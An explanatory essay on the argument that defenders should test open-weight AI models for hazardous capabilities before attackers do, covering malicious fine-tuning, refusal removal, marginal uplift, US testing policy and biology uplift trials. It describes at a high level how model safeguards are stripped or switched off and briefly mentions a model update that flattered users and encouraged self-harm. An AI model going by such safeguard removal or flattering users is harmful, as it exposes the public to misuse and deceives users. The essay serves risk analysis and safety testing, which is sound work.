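# The argument that attackers will elicit open-weight capabilities anyway, so defenders must look first

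## The argument and its terms

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Most people who download one want a cheap assistant or something to study, but a few may want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some people who work on AI safety therefore argue that malicious actors will find whatever dangerous capabilities a public model has, so defenders should find them first. They make the same argument about closed models that outsiders can train further. "Defenders" is used loosely to include the model's developer, government institutes that test AI, academic researchers, and the people who would have to respond to an attack, such as network security teams and public health agencies.

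### What a release of weights permits

To run a language model, software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers, and reads the result as a prediction of what text should come next. The stored numbers are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes them as the parameters that determine how a model generates outputs. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, and whatever the model has learned about chemistry or computer code is stored in them.

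A company with a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets customers send in questions. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who compared a model to a helper. He said some companies control how a customer deals with the helper, while an open-weight model is one "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

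Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it unmonitored, train it on new material and share copies. If the developer supplied a separate filter to block harmful requests, the user can switch it off, a step that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The download usually leaves out the training data and the code that produced the model, which is why Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" to the more familiar "open source". They also point out that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so not everyone can make full use of a free download.

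A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and returned to the previous version after people outside the company found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it within hours because they had "accidentally missed" a required safety test, as they said in a post that Android Authority reproduced. By then several people had copied the model and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

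*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread. But an open-weight model can't be fixed after release the way ordinary software can. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, the maker issues a fix and most users install it. A developer can also publish a safer version of an open-weight model, but an attacker who has the old file will keep using it. This gives developers a reason to test early.

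### Training a model through its provider

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and fine-tuning access is the ability to do that. Anyone who has downloaded the weights has this access permanently. A customer can also buy it from a company that keeps its weights private. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer sends questions to the altered copy without receiving the weights.

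This arrangement lets the provider intervene at several points. Microsoft screens the uploaded examples and fails the training job if it detects harmful content above a set severity, then tests the altered model before the customer can use it. OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks* guide. It also warns organisations whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds. If an organisation continues after the warning, usually for seven days, it loses access.

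A provider can also shut down its fine-tuning service, but a developer cannot disable model weights that other people have already downloaded. OpenAI is shutting down its service, and its *Supervised fine-tuning* page says that new users can no longer get access. Existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice that one of them quoted in a forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

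These controls can fail. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, warned that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, even though the customer never has access to the weights. So the argument for looking first also applies to closed models. But defenders who find a danger in a closed model, unlike an open one, have an obvious next step, which is to get the provider to block it.

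### Uncovering an ability and adding one

Elicitation means finding the most a model can do, through better prompts, tools such as a web browser, or further training. Defenders worry about hazardous capabilities, which are abilities that would materially help someone cause severe harm. In this debate, the harm is mostly from biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, but this training leaves much of a model's knowledge in place. Refusal removal reverses the training, so the model answers these requests, but only as well as its existing knowledge allows. Further training on specialist material, or on a task with rewards for success, may instead produce a model that can do things the released model could not.

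In the OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) use the term malicious fine-tuning (MFT) for training a model as an attacker would, to estimate the worst that someone could make it do. The term covers both "anti-refusal training" and "domain-specific capability training". Its boundary is slightly blurred because, as they note, someone who trains a model in general science or computer security for good reasons may also strengthen a dangerous ability.

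Removing a model's refusals is much easier for an attacker than adding a dangerous ability. Some critics also see a moral difference between a defender who uncovers such an ability and one who adds it.

Marginal uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what existing tools and sources already give. A model with a hazardous capability can make very little practical difference if that uplift is small. For example, if a model explains a procedure that is available in any university library, the explanation provides almost no uplift, even if it looks alarming. Wallace and colleagues call nearly the same idea "differential harm", and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, calls it "marginal risk". As Zhang says, the hard part is agreeing on the baseline. A novice may gain a lot from a model that doesn't help a professional, and a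 model that looks impressive compared with last year's open models may add little for someone who can already misuse a better closed one.

### The argument in numbered premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Attackers have access. They can download the weights, or they can train the model further through a provider's service.
2. They will look. Some people who want to cause severe harm will put work into drawing hazardous capabilities out of the model.
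3. They will succeed. Their work will turn up the hazardous capabilities that the model has, whether or not any defender has looked.
4. Defenders lose little by looking first. Their search barely raises the chance that attackers succeed or the speed at which they do, and its cost is small beside the harm at stake.
5. Defenders gain time. Because they know early, they can prevent part of the harm, for instance by holding back a release, repairing vulnerable software or tightening the checks on orders for synthetic DNA.
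6. Therefore defenders should look.

Wallace and colleagues start from a practical version of this argument. Developers of open-weight models had been reporting how often a model refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues consider such tests flawed because they measure the model as released, while a determined attacker may retrain it first.

Premises 1 to 3 support premise 4, because if attackers would have found the capability without help, then the defenders' search did not give it to them. They do not support premise 5, and on their own they do not imply that defenders should do anything. A person can therefore believe that attackers are sure to succeed and still reject the conclusion, on the ground that nobody could do anything useful with the warning. Someone who doubts that attackers will get far can also accept the conclusion, because they think a careful search takes little effort.

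The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that defenders will find roughly what attackers would find. A laboratory that looks in the wrong place, or gives up sooner than attackers would, may come away falsely reassured.

### What "anyway" can mean

People usually shorten premises 1 to 3 to the claim that attackers will elicit the capability anyway. "Anyway" leaves unclear whether attackers are certain to find the capability or only likely to. If they are certain to find it, a defender's search cannot make discovery more likely. If they are only likely to, the search could raise the probability through a leak, a published technique, or just the news that eliciting the capability is possible. Anyone making the argument then has to show that the increase is small.

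"They will find it" is also unclear about timing, since it may mean within a week of release or within ten years. If attackers get a capability two years early, hospitals, software firms and governments have two fewer years to prepare. Zhang therefore includes time horizon among the six attributes testers should use to describe an attacker, along with technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure and money.

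Defenders may also have a head start that does not depend on open models. Capabilities tend to appear first in the best closed models, then in open-weight models after a lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes that lag as preparation time for cyber defenders who can use the closed models.

Then there is the matter of how much attackers will get. Wallace and colleagues imagine an adversary with strong training infrastructure, the skill to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, though without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Few attackers look like that. Tse and colleagues sort them into four tiers:

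- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and do not alter the weights;
- skilled developers working with a single machine;
- professional teams capable of full retraining;
- well-resourced actors with expertise, data and money comparable to a developer's own.

If "anyway" means "as well as an expert laboratory could", the claim is true only of the top of this list, if at all. But Tse and colleagues add that the tiers interact. One capable team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download, so a single success may be enough for refusal removal. This applies less well to added ability, since a group that has spent heavily on training a model for an attack has good reasons to keep it private.

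These readings have conflicting implications. If attackers will certainly extract every capability within days, the defenders' search gives little away, but it also provides almost no extra time to prepare unless they finished it before the release. If attackers will probably extract some of the capabilities over several years, defenders have plenty of time to use a warning, but their work could also do much more to speed attackers up or take them further than they would have gone. Anyone who uses the fast reading to show that looking is harmless and the slow reading to show that it is useful has changed assumptions partway through the argument.

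### What "defenders should look" can mean

The mildest version of the conclusion is that someone should test what open-weight models can do. A single government laboratory could do this after a model's release and share the results only with the agencies that need to know. This version requires that the laboratory can keep its work contained, that somebody can act on the findings, and that attackers have at least a fair chance of succeeding.

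In a stronger version of the argument, testing must come before release. AISI calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases, and Tse and colleagues call it a necessary one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, went further in July 2026 and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He accepts that this would be effective only if it were global and included China.

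The claim that attackers will elicit the capabilities anyway gives little support to testing before release. Attackers do not yet have the weights, so premise 1 is false until the developer releases them, and the developer can keep it false by withholding them, unless a rival has already published something just as capable. The case for testing before release depends instead on the developer being willing to change course after a bad result. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, whose developer let vetted security partners evaluate it first and published the full weights only once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete.

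The argument also depends on reassuring test results being informative. Zhang quotes February 2026 testimony to the Canadian House of Commons by David Krueger, a machine learning professor at Mila in Montreal, who said that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a clean result should count for less in a release decision than an alarming one.

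The strongest version of the argument is that defenders should also publish what they find. This requires two further premises, that readers outside the laboratory can use the information to protect people and that publication helps them more than it helps attackers. The second premise depends heavily on what the laboratory publishes. A statement that a model falls below some danger threshold gives an attacker very little. A published method, meaning a public description, dataset or tool that lets others repeat an elicitation, may give a good deal more, and the retrained model itself would give the most. Wallace and colleagues described their procedure only at a high level and did not release the retrained weights, but someone who agrees that they were right to run the tests could still object to what they published.

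People who agree that some attackers will try to elicit an open-weight model's capabilities disagree about whether defenders should do so first. Supporters argue that a release is permanent and attackers are capable, so an early warning is worth the modest risk of obtaining it. Others think the added danger is small, because attackers can already get most of what an open model offers from other models, tools and written sources. The harshest critics argue that defenders' own elicitation does harm by producing abilities and methods that attackers would otherwise have reached later or not at all.

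## The case for defenders looking first

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked for views on AI models with public weights. OpenAI (2024) replied that the freedom to adapt an open model is one of its most useful features, but that malicious people can use it to strengthen the model's harmful abilities. It said a developer assessing a release should therefore test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. The same passage appears in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released that August with the company's own open-weight models.

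### Testing the model an attacker would have

Tests of the released version can mislead. Wallace and colleagues report that the released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The score showed that the refusals worked, but it did not measure the model's knowledge.

OpenAI therefore retrained the model to see whether an attacker could raise it to the level the company calls High. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would take attackers much further in biology than existing open models did. It concluded that the answer to both questions was no and released the model.

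Eric Wallace, first author of the paper on these tests, wrote in a post quoted by Infosecurity Magazine that the aim was to "estimate a rough 'upper bound' on the possible harms from adversaries". If OpenAI's engineers, using the company's best training methods, can't make a model dangerous, a weaker attacker probably can't either. Supporters of looking first therefore want defenders to try hard, because a half-hearted test that finds nothing is very little evidence that attackers would fail.

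But the bound covers only the attacker the testers had in mind. OpenAI asked METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its methods before the release. METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than the attacker in the tests. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the new weights, which other people then develop further. Nor did METR judge whether OpenAI should release the model, so its involvement supports looking first but not the decision to release.

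Government testers at AISI give a technical reason for the same practice. Auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers cannot assess what someone could do by modifying it, so they need full access to the weights. AISI's safeguards researchers consider full-access audits and filtering harmful material out of the training data the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. They want the audits to inform the decision to release, and they list keeping the weights private as one option for a high-risk model.

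### Amodei's proposal and the American exemption

Amodei called for mandatory testing during a commercial and political fight over open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and US officials were considering restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open weights, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business.

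In Anthropic's published reply, Amodei rejected a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He wanted developers to test models directly before release for cyber and biological dangers and for alignment problems, meaning a tendency to act against their developers' intentions. Whether open models pose a greater risk, and whether anyone can reduce it, is "something that should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", he said. He also spoke well of industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

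Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it is fair to question Amodei's motives. His rule would apply to Anthropic too, but it would restrict open-weight developers more, because they can't rely on filters and monitoring to make a dangerous model safe enough to release. That difference comes from what developers can control after release, and it would exist whoever had proposed the rule.

The US government has since chosen nearly the opposite policy. On August 4, 2026, White House officials told AI companies that open-weight models would not go through the administration's new voluntary tests. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes the decision as a setback for Amodei. The administration designed the tests for models with sophisticated hacking abilities, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight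 models will not be put through*. Also on August 4, five Democratic senators asked for a law to make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published its testing framework, so outsiders can't easily assess the reasons for the exemption.

Anyone persuaded by the case for looking first will think the exemption is backwards, since a missed danger is harder to correct in an open model than in a closed one. The practical defence of the exemption is that many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and the US government can't make Chinese developers hand over their models before release. But a government laboratory can download a public model and test it after release without anyone's permission.

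Companies that favour open weights made a different argument in the July letter, quoted by CBS News: attackers will have advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to "detect, simulate, and respond to emerging threats". This supports giving defenders the model, but is compatible with releasing it to everyone at once. OpenAI signed the letter after first abstaining, so a company can support both broad access and testing before release.

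Some proposals make testing part of a plan to increase the number of open models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without the usual antitrust risks. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model had passed independent risk evaluations.

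### Why not looking is a poor precaution

Testing a model before release gives a developer choices that it may not have afterwards. Companies with closed models can still discover problems after release. OpenAI, for example, worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own machines, and neither company would have seen them. Testing before release may therefore be the last chance for the developer of an open model to act on a problem.

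Even some companies that defend open weights accept much of this argument. In a joint paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that once an organisation holds the weights, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They add that the risk also depends on how people use a model and what protections they put around it. A laboratory can't test all of those uses in advance, and OpenAI likewise wrote in 2023 that there is a limit to what it can learn in a lab. The loss of control after release is therefore a strong reason to test, but a clean result can't rule out risks from uses that weren't tested.

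The developer also needs the results to decide whether to release at all. Under the rules OpenAI described in 2024, it would not deploy a model it rated High or Critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. Attackers can remove many of those safeguards from an open model. A bad result therefore leaves the developer with two main options, keeping the weights private or delaying release while others prepare. OpenAI suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to improve their cyber defences. It also proposed tighter screening of synthetic DNA orders and better detection of new outbreaks to protect against biological threats.

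OpenAI compared this to responsible disclosure, in which security researchers keep a software flaw quiet for a while so its maker can fix it. The comparison holds for a model that helps people attack vulnerable software, because the software's maker can issue a fix. It works less well for biology, where there may be no comparable fix and preparation may take public agencies years.

Developers also have to decide what counts as a bad result. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability, but did not share them or explain how it had set them. Outsiders therefore can't tell what results would have stopped the release of gpt-oss. The tests still have some value, but this makes them weaker public evidence that OpenAI would have held the model back after a bad result.

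The weights contain the same knowledge whether or not the developer has examined them, and attackers can start experimenting without the developer's notes. A developer who avoids looking so that there are no findings to leak therefore still leaves attackers free to find that knowledge themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote in its 2024 comments to the US agency that people have repeatedly got more out of finished models through new prompting techniques, added tools and fine-tuning, in ways that are hard to predict. A public release lets many more people try these methods.

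MIRI says that no current method can reliably rule out a capability, even after training. This supports looking first because it suggests that outsiders are more likely to discover capabilities after release. It also means that defenders' own search can fail. A few specialists working for several weeks before a release may miss something that thousands of users find over the next two years, so looking first gives defenders only a chance of an early warning.

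OpenAI said that testing a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to develop would take at most a small fraction of that sum. It did not think developers of much cheaper models should have to run such tests, because the tests could use up a large part of their budgets and the models seemed unlikely to be very dangerous. gpt-oss is hard to place in either group. OpenAI says training the larger version took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding staff and earlier research. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined could spend a similar sum on retraining alone. A thorough worst-case test may therefore be a serious expense for a small open-weight developer, although it would still cost far less than a major attack.

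### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of any real risk. It uses five quantities:

- p, independent discovery, is the chance that attackers find and use a capability if defenders never look.
- q is the same chance once defenders have looked. It is higher than p if their work leaks or teaches attackers something.
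- s is the share of the expected harm that defenders prevent because they knew early.
- H is the harm if attackers succeed and nobody has prepared.
- c is the cost of testing, in the same units as H.

If defenders don't look, the expected harm is p times H. A 60% chance of 100 units of harm, for example, counts as 60. If they do look, the chance changes from p to q, early action removes the share s, and they pay c. Looking is better when

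q(1 − s)H + c < pH.

The same condition takes a more intuitive form if the terms move around:

qsH > (q − p)H + c.

The left side is the harm the warning prevents. The right side is the harm the defenders' own work adds, plus the cost of testing.

Suppose looking leaks nothing, so that q equals p, and takes almost no resources. Looking is then worthwhile for any s above zero, however small p is, as long as there is some chance of an attack. A defender in that position doesn't need to claim that attackers will find the capability anyway.

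How likely attackers are to elicit a capability anyway matters when defenders' findings might leak. If p, the chance that attackers succeed without a leak, is 0.6, a leak that made success certain would raise their chances by only two-thirds. If p is 0.05, the same leak would multiply their chances by 20. Let s be the share of the harm that defenders can prevent by looking first. Once p is above 1 − s, no leak can make looking the worse choice, leaving aside the resources it takes. For instance, if s is 0.2 and a leak makes success certain, 80% of the harm remains, which is less than the 90% expected without looking if p is 0.9.

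### Three cases

The cases below all set s at 0.2 and c at 2.

| Case | p | q | H | Harm without looking | Added by leak | Prevented by warning | Harm and cost with looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers, severe harm | 0.6 | 0.66 | 100 | 60 | 6 | 13.2 | 54.8 |
| Attackers who would probably fail alone | 0.05 | 0.10 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Capable attackers, little added harm | 0.6 | 0.66 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.32 | 7.28 |

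When attackers are capable and the harm is severe, the expected loss is 54.8 if defenders look and 60 if they don't. The defenders' work makes an attack more likely, which adds 6 units of expected harm. But an attack was already likely, so the warning can prevent a lot of harm. In this example, looking is worthwhile until q reaches about 0.73, so it would still be worthwhile if the leak were twice as large as assumed.

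When attackers would probably fail alone, looking is worse than not looking, with a total of 10 units against 5. The leak adds 5 units of harm, slightly less than the 6 it adds with capable attackers, but here it doubles the danger. The warning prevents only 2 units because little harm was expected without the leak. This case represents the objection that defenders create the threat they are preparing for, by producing an ability or a method that attackers would not have reached. Looking would still be worse, by 8 to 5, if the test added nothing to the total. It would also be worse if nothing leaked, because the test would add 2 units and prevent only 1.

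When attackers are capable but the model adds little harm, looking is the worse choice, at 7.28 against 6 for not looking (lower is better). H falls from 100 to 10 here because it should count only the harm that the open model adds to what attackers could do without it. Critics who say marginal uplift is small are objecting that the test wastes money and expert time, not that it is dangerous. If the test's cost fell below 0.72, looking would be the better choice again.

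This objection calls for care because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, a series of open models can reach a dangerous level even if each adds little to the one before. They therefore recommend that developers weigh absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A company that skips the test whenever the latest increase looks small could miss the point at which the total risk becomes serious.

The assumed cost of testing is also high for the worst harms. With H at 100 and c at 2, testing costs a fiftieth of the harm it addresses. That would be $20 million for a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, and for a pandemic it would be far more than any laboratory spends on testing one model. When the possible harm is that large, the disagreement is mostly about p, q and s.

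### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's largest omission is timing. Suppose attackers would succeed in 2032 without help, and a leak lets them succeed in 2028. If p and q cover the whole period up to 2035, both equal 1, and the calculation shows no loss from the leak, even though the public has four fewer years to prepare. Anyone using these numbers has to choose a period and decide how much an earlier attack matters within it.

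The benefit also depends on timing. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites AISI's estimate that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Defenders who have already studied a closed model may know roughly what open-weight models will soon be able to do. In that case, s should include only the extra harm they prevent by testing the open model too.

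The value of s also depends on whether the test comes before or after release. A developer who finds a serious danger before release can withhold the weights, which might prevent nearly all of the harm. If s rises from 0.2 to 0.9 when attackers would probably fail alone, the total with looking falls from 10 to 3, which makes looking the better choice. A value that high requires a developer willing to withhold the model and no rival about to publish a similar one. The calculation also ignores what the public loses if a false alarm leads the developer to withhold a useful model. Once the weights are public, s depends on what software firms, health agencies and others can do with the warning.

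Defenders also cannot choose s and q separately. Telling more hospitals or network operators about a danger may help them prepare, but it also makes the information more likely to reach an attacker. OpenAI tried to limit this problem by publishing only a general account of its retraining, and Wallace and colleagues judged that the benefits of openness about the process outweighed what an attacker might learn. In terms of the calculation, they were estimating that q would stay close to p.

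A single value of p also hides large differences between attackers. A state agency might have a 90% chance of eliciting a capability on its own, while each of a hundred amateurs has almost none. The chance that someone succeeds would then be at least 90%, which makes a leak look nearly harmless. But the leak could help the amateurs a great deal, even if it did little for the agency, and the calculation counts one successful attack the same as fifty. The benefit of early warning would also depend on the attacker. Stricter checks on DNA orders might stop most of the amateurs but do little to hinder a state that can make its own DNA.

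## How much open models add to what attackers can already do

Some critics of looking first think an elicited capability matters only if it gives attackers more than they already get from search engines, existing tools and other AI models. That difference has been hard to measure.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this view into a method. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and EleutherAI, but the method doesn't assume that the added risk will be low. When readers of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology took "marginal risk" to mean a small risk, the authors replied that the term meant only a comparison with closed models and existing technology.

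### Six steps, applied to software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate their six-step method with automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find exploitable flaws in other software.

1. Identify the threat. Here the possible attackers range from lone hackers to state-backed groups, and they want a model to find flaws for them.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long used automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. They also need only one working flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
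3. Describe the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose a whole system. They also run detection tools on their own code and pay outsiders who report problems.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this work with open models. They doubted that closed models would reliably stop such users either, since most people who ask a model to find flaws in code have good reasons.
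5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. Defenders can add language models to their own detection tools, and they know their own systems better than an intruder does.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and pay to use them, and that stronger models won't tip the balance towards attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they were judging the models of early 2024. Anyone who relies on that conclusion today has to repeat the fourth step with current models and check the assumptions in the sixth. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives some support to the assumption about tools, but only for defenders who can use closed models.

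Kapoor and colleagues applied the same six steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent and reached the opposite answer. People could already fake such images with photo-editing software, but open models made it much easier for non-experts, and many of these models run on an ordinary phone or laptop. Victims had already suffered clear harm, and good defences seemed hard to find.

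Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the method and found six of them incomplete. They said this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk. They admit that the method leaves out the benefits of a release and cannot handle risks that nobody has thought of. The second gap matters for defenders who want to look first, because they elicit a model's abilities partly to find something unexpected, and the method applies only to threats that someone has already named.

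### The choice of baseline

When the baseline is a closed model, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that it is safe, because its safeguards can fail too.

They defended this point in the newsletter's comments with the example of spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent email tailored to one recipient. They argued that a closed model can't reliably refuse to write such emails, because the text looks innocent and only the link or attachment does harm. A reader answered that the company running a closed model can see the customer's account and all their requests, so it has a better chance of noticing a campaign. The reader's point applies more to a criminal who sends thousands of messages than to one who needs a single convincing email.

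### An early experiment without an internet-only group

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on open models and biological weapons. Seventeen people in the Boston area, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, had one to three hours to work out how someone could obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. They had to pose as terrorists and state their aims openly.

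Participants put their questions to two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. One was the ordinary chat version. Outside developers had modified the other to answer any request, and the researchers trained it further on published virology papers.

The ordinary version of the model almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the modified one nearly always complied. No participant obtained enough information to get the virus, though one came very close. When the researchers then questioned the modified model themselves, they found that it could supply the missing information to a user who asked the right questions and recognised its mistakes.

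Removing the refusals cost about $200. The extra training on virology papers cost about $20, but as far as the researchers could tell, it didn't make the model more accurate or capable. In this small case, at least, it was easier to elicit what the model already knew than to add to it.

Participants could also search the web, but nobody worked with the web alone. The experiment therefore shows what the refusals were holding back, but not how much the modified model helped beyond an ordinary search. The researchers who proposed the six-step method called the study "a cautionary tale" for this reason in an article for Stanford HAI. Kapoor and colleagues also cite two other early studies, which found that access to language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack.

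Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They argued that a model gathers the information, explains it and helps a novice judge whether a plan is realistic, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". They did not claim that the information was unavailable elsewhere. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, made a similar point to Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, contrasting getting a complete answer to a typed question with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". This is plausible, but to measure how much easier a model makes the task, researchers need a comparison group that uses only the internet.

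### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger experiment in the summer of 2025, this time with an internet-only group and real laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no experience with the techniques involved. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before a statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to screen for dangerous requests.

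The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a simple laboratory virus and measure genetic material. The staff told them what to achieve but not how to do it, and the judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

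Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three central tasks as their main measure before the trial began. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with language models greatly lowering the success rate, greatly raising it or having no effect.

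The models may have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was slightly larger, and statistically significant, among participants who attended nearly every session. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues split the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

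Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that a language model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison. But it uses much more of the data and is the best available estimate of how much the models of that time helped beginners with laboratory work.

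Five people also completed the central tasks with nothing but the internet. The baseline for a determined beginner is low, but it isn't zero.

### Why the models helped so little

Before the trial, there were good reasons to expect a larger effect. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the trial's authors. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the central tasks, compared with 12% of people without them.

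One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and demonstration. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. But the models also gave bad advice, often producing incorrect sequences and recommending the wrong materials in the DNA assembly task. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and also concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire.

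These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the main problem was poor lab technique, a model that knows more biology would help only a little. If it was wrong answers from the model, better models could fix that fairly quickly, and the trial would soon be out of date.

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the novices also got less out of the models than they could have. It tested people on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had taken.

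The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Hindustan Times reported that on one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with models averaged 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help. A novice who learned to ask better questions, or when to trust the answers, could therefore gain more from the same model.

Zhang and colleagues worked with small groups, ten people on the written problems and 47 on the coding problems, and they too used models from mid-2025. Their result doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, because the two studies measured different things. A language model can make a beginner much better at answering biology questions while leaving them nearly as likely to fail at laboratory work.

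### What the trial can say about stronger models

The trial gives fairly good evidence that the best closed models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary students into competent virologists in eight weeks. Unmodified open models of the time would probably have done no better, since they were generally weaker. But the trial did not compare open models with closed ones or test models retrained for these tasks.

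The trial is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result therefore doesn't prove that language models add nothing.

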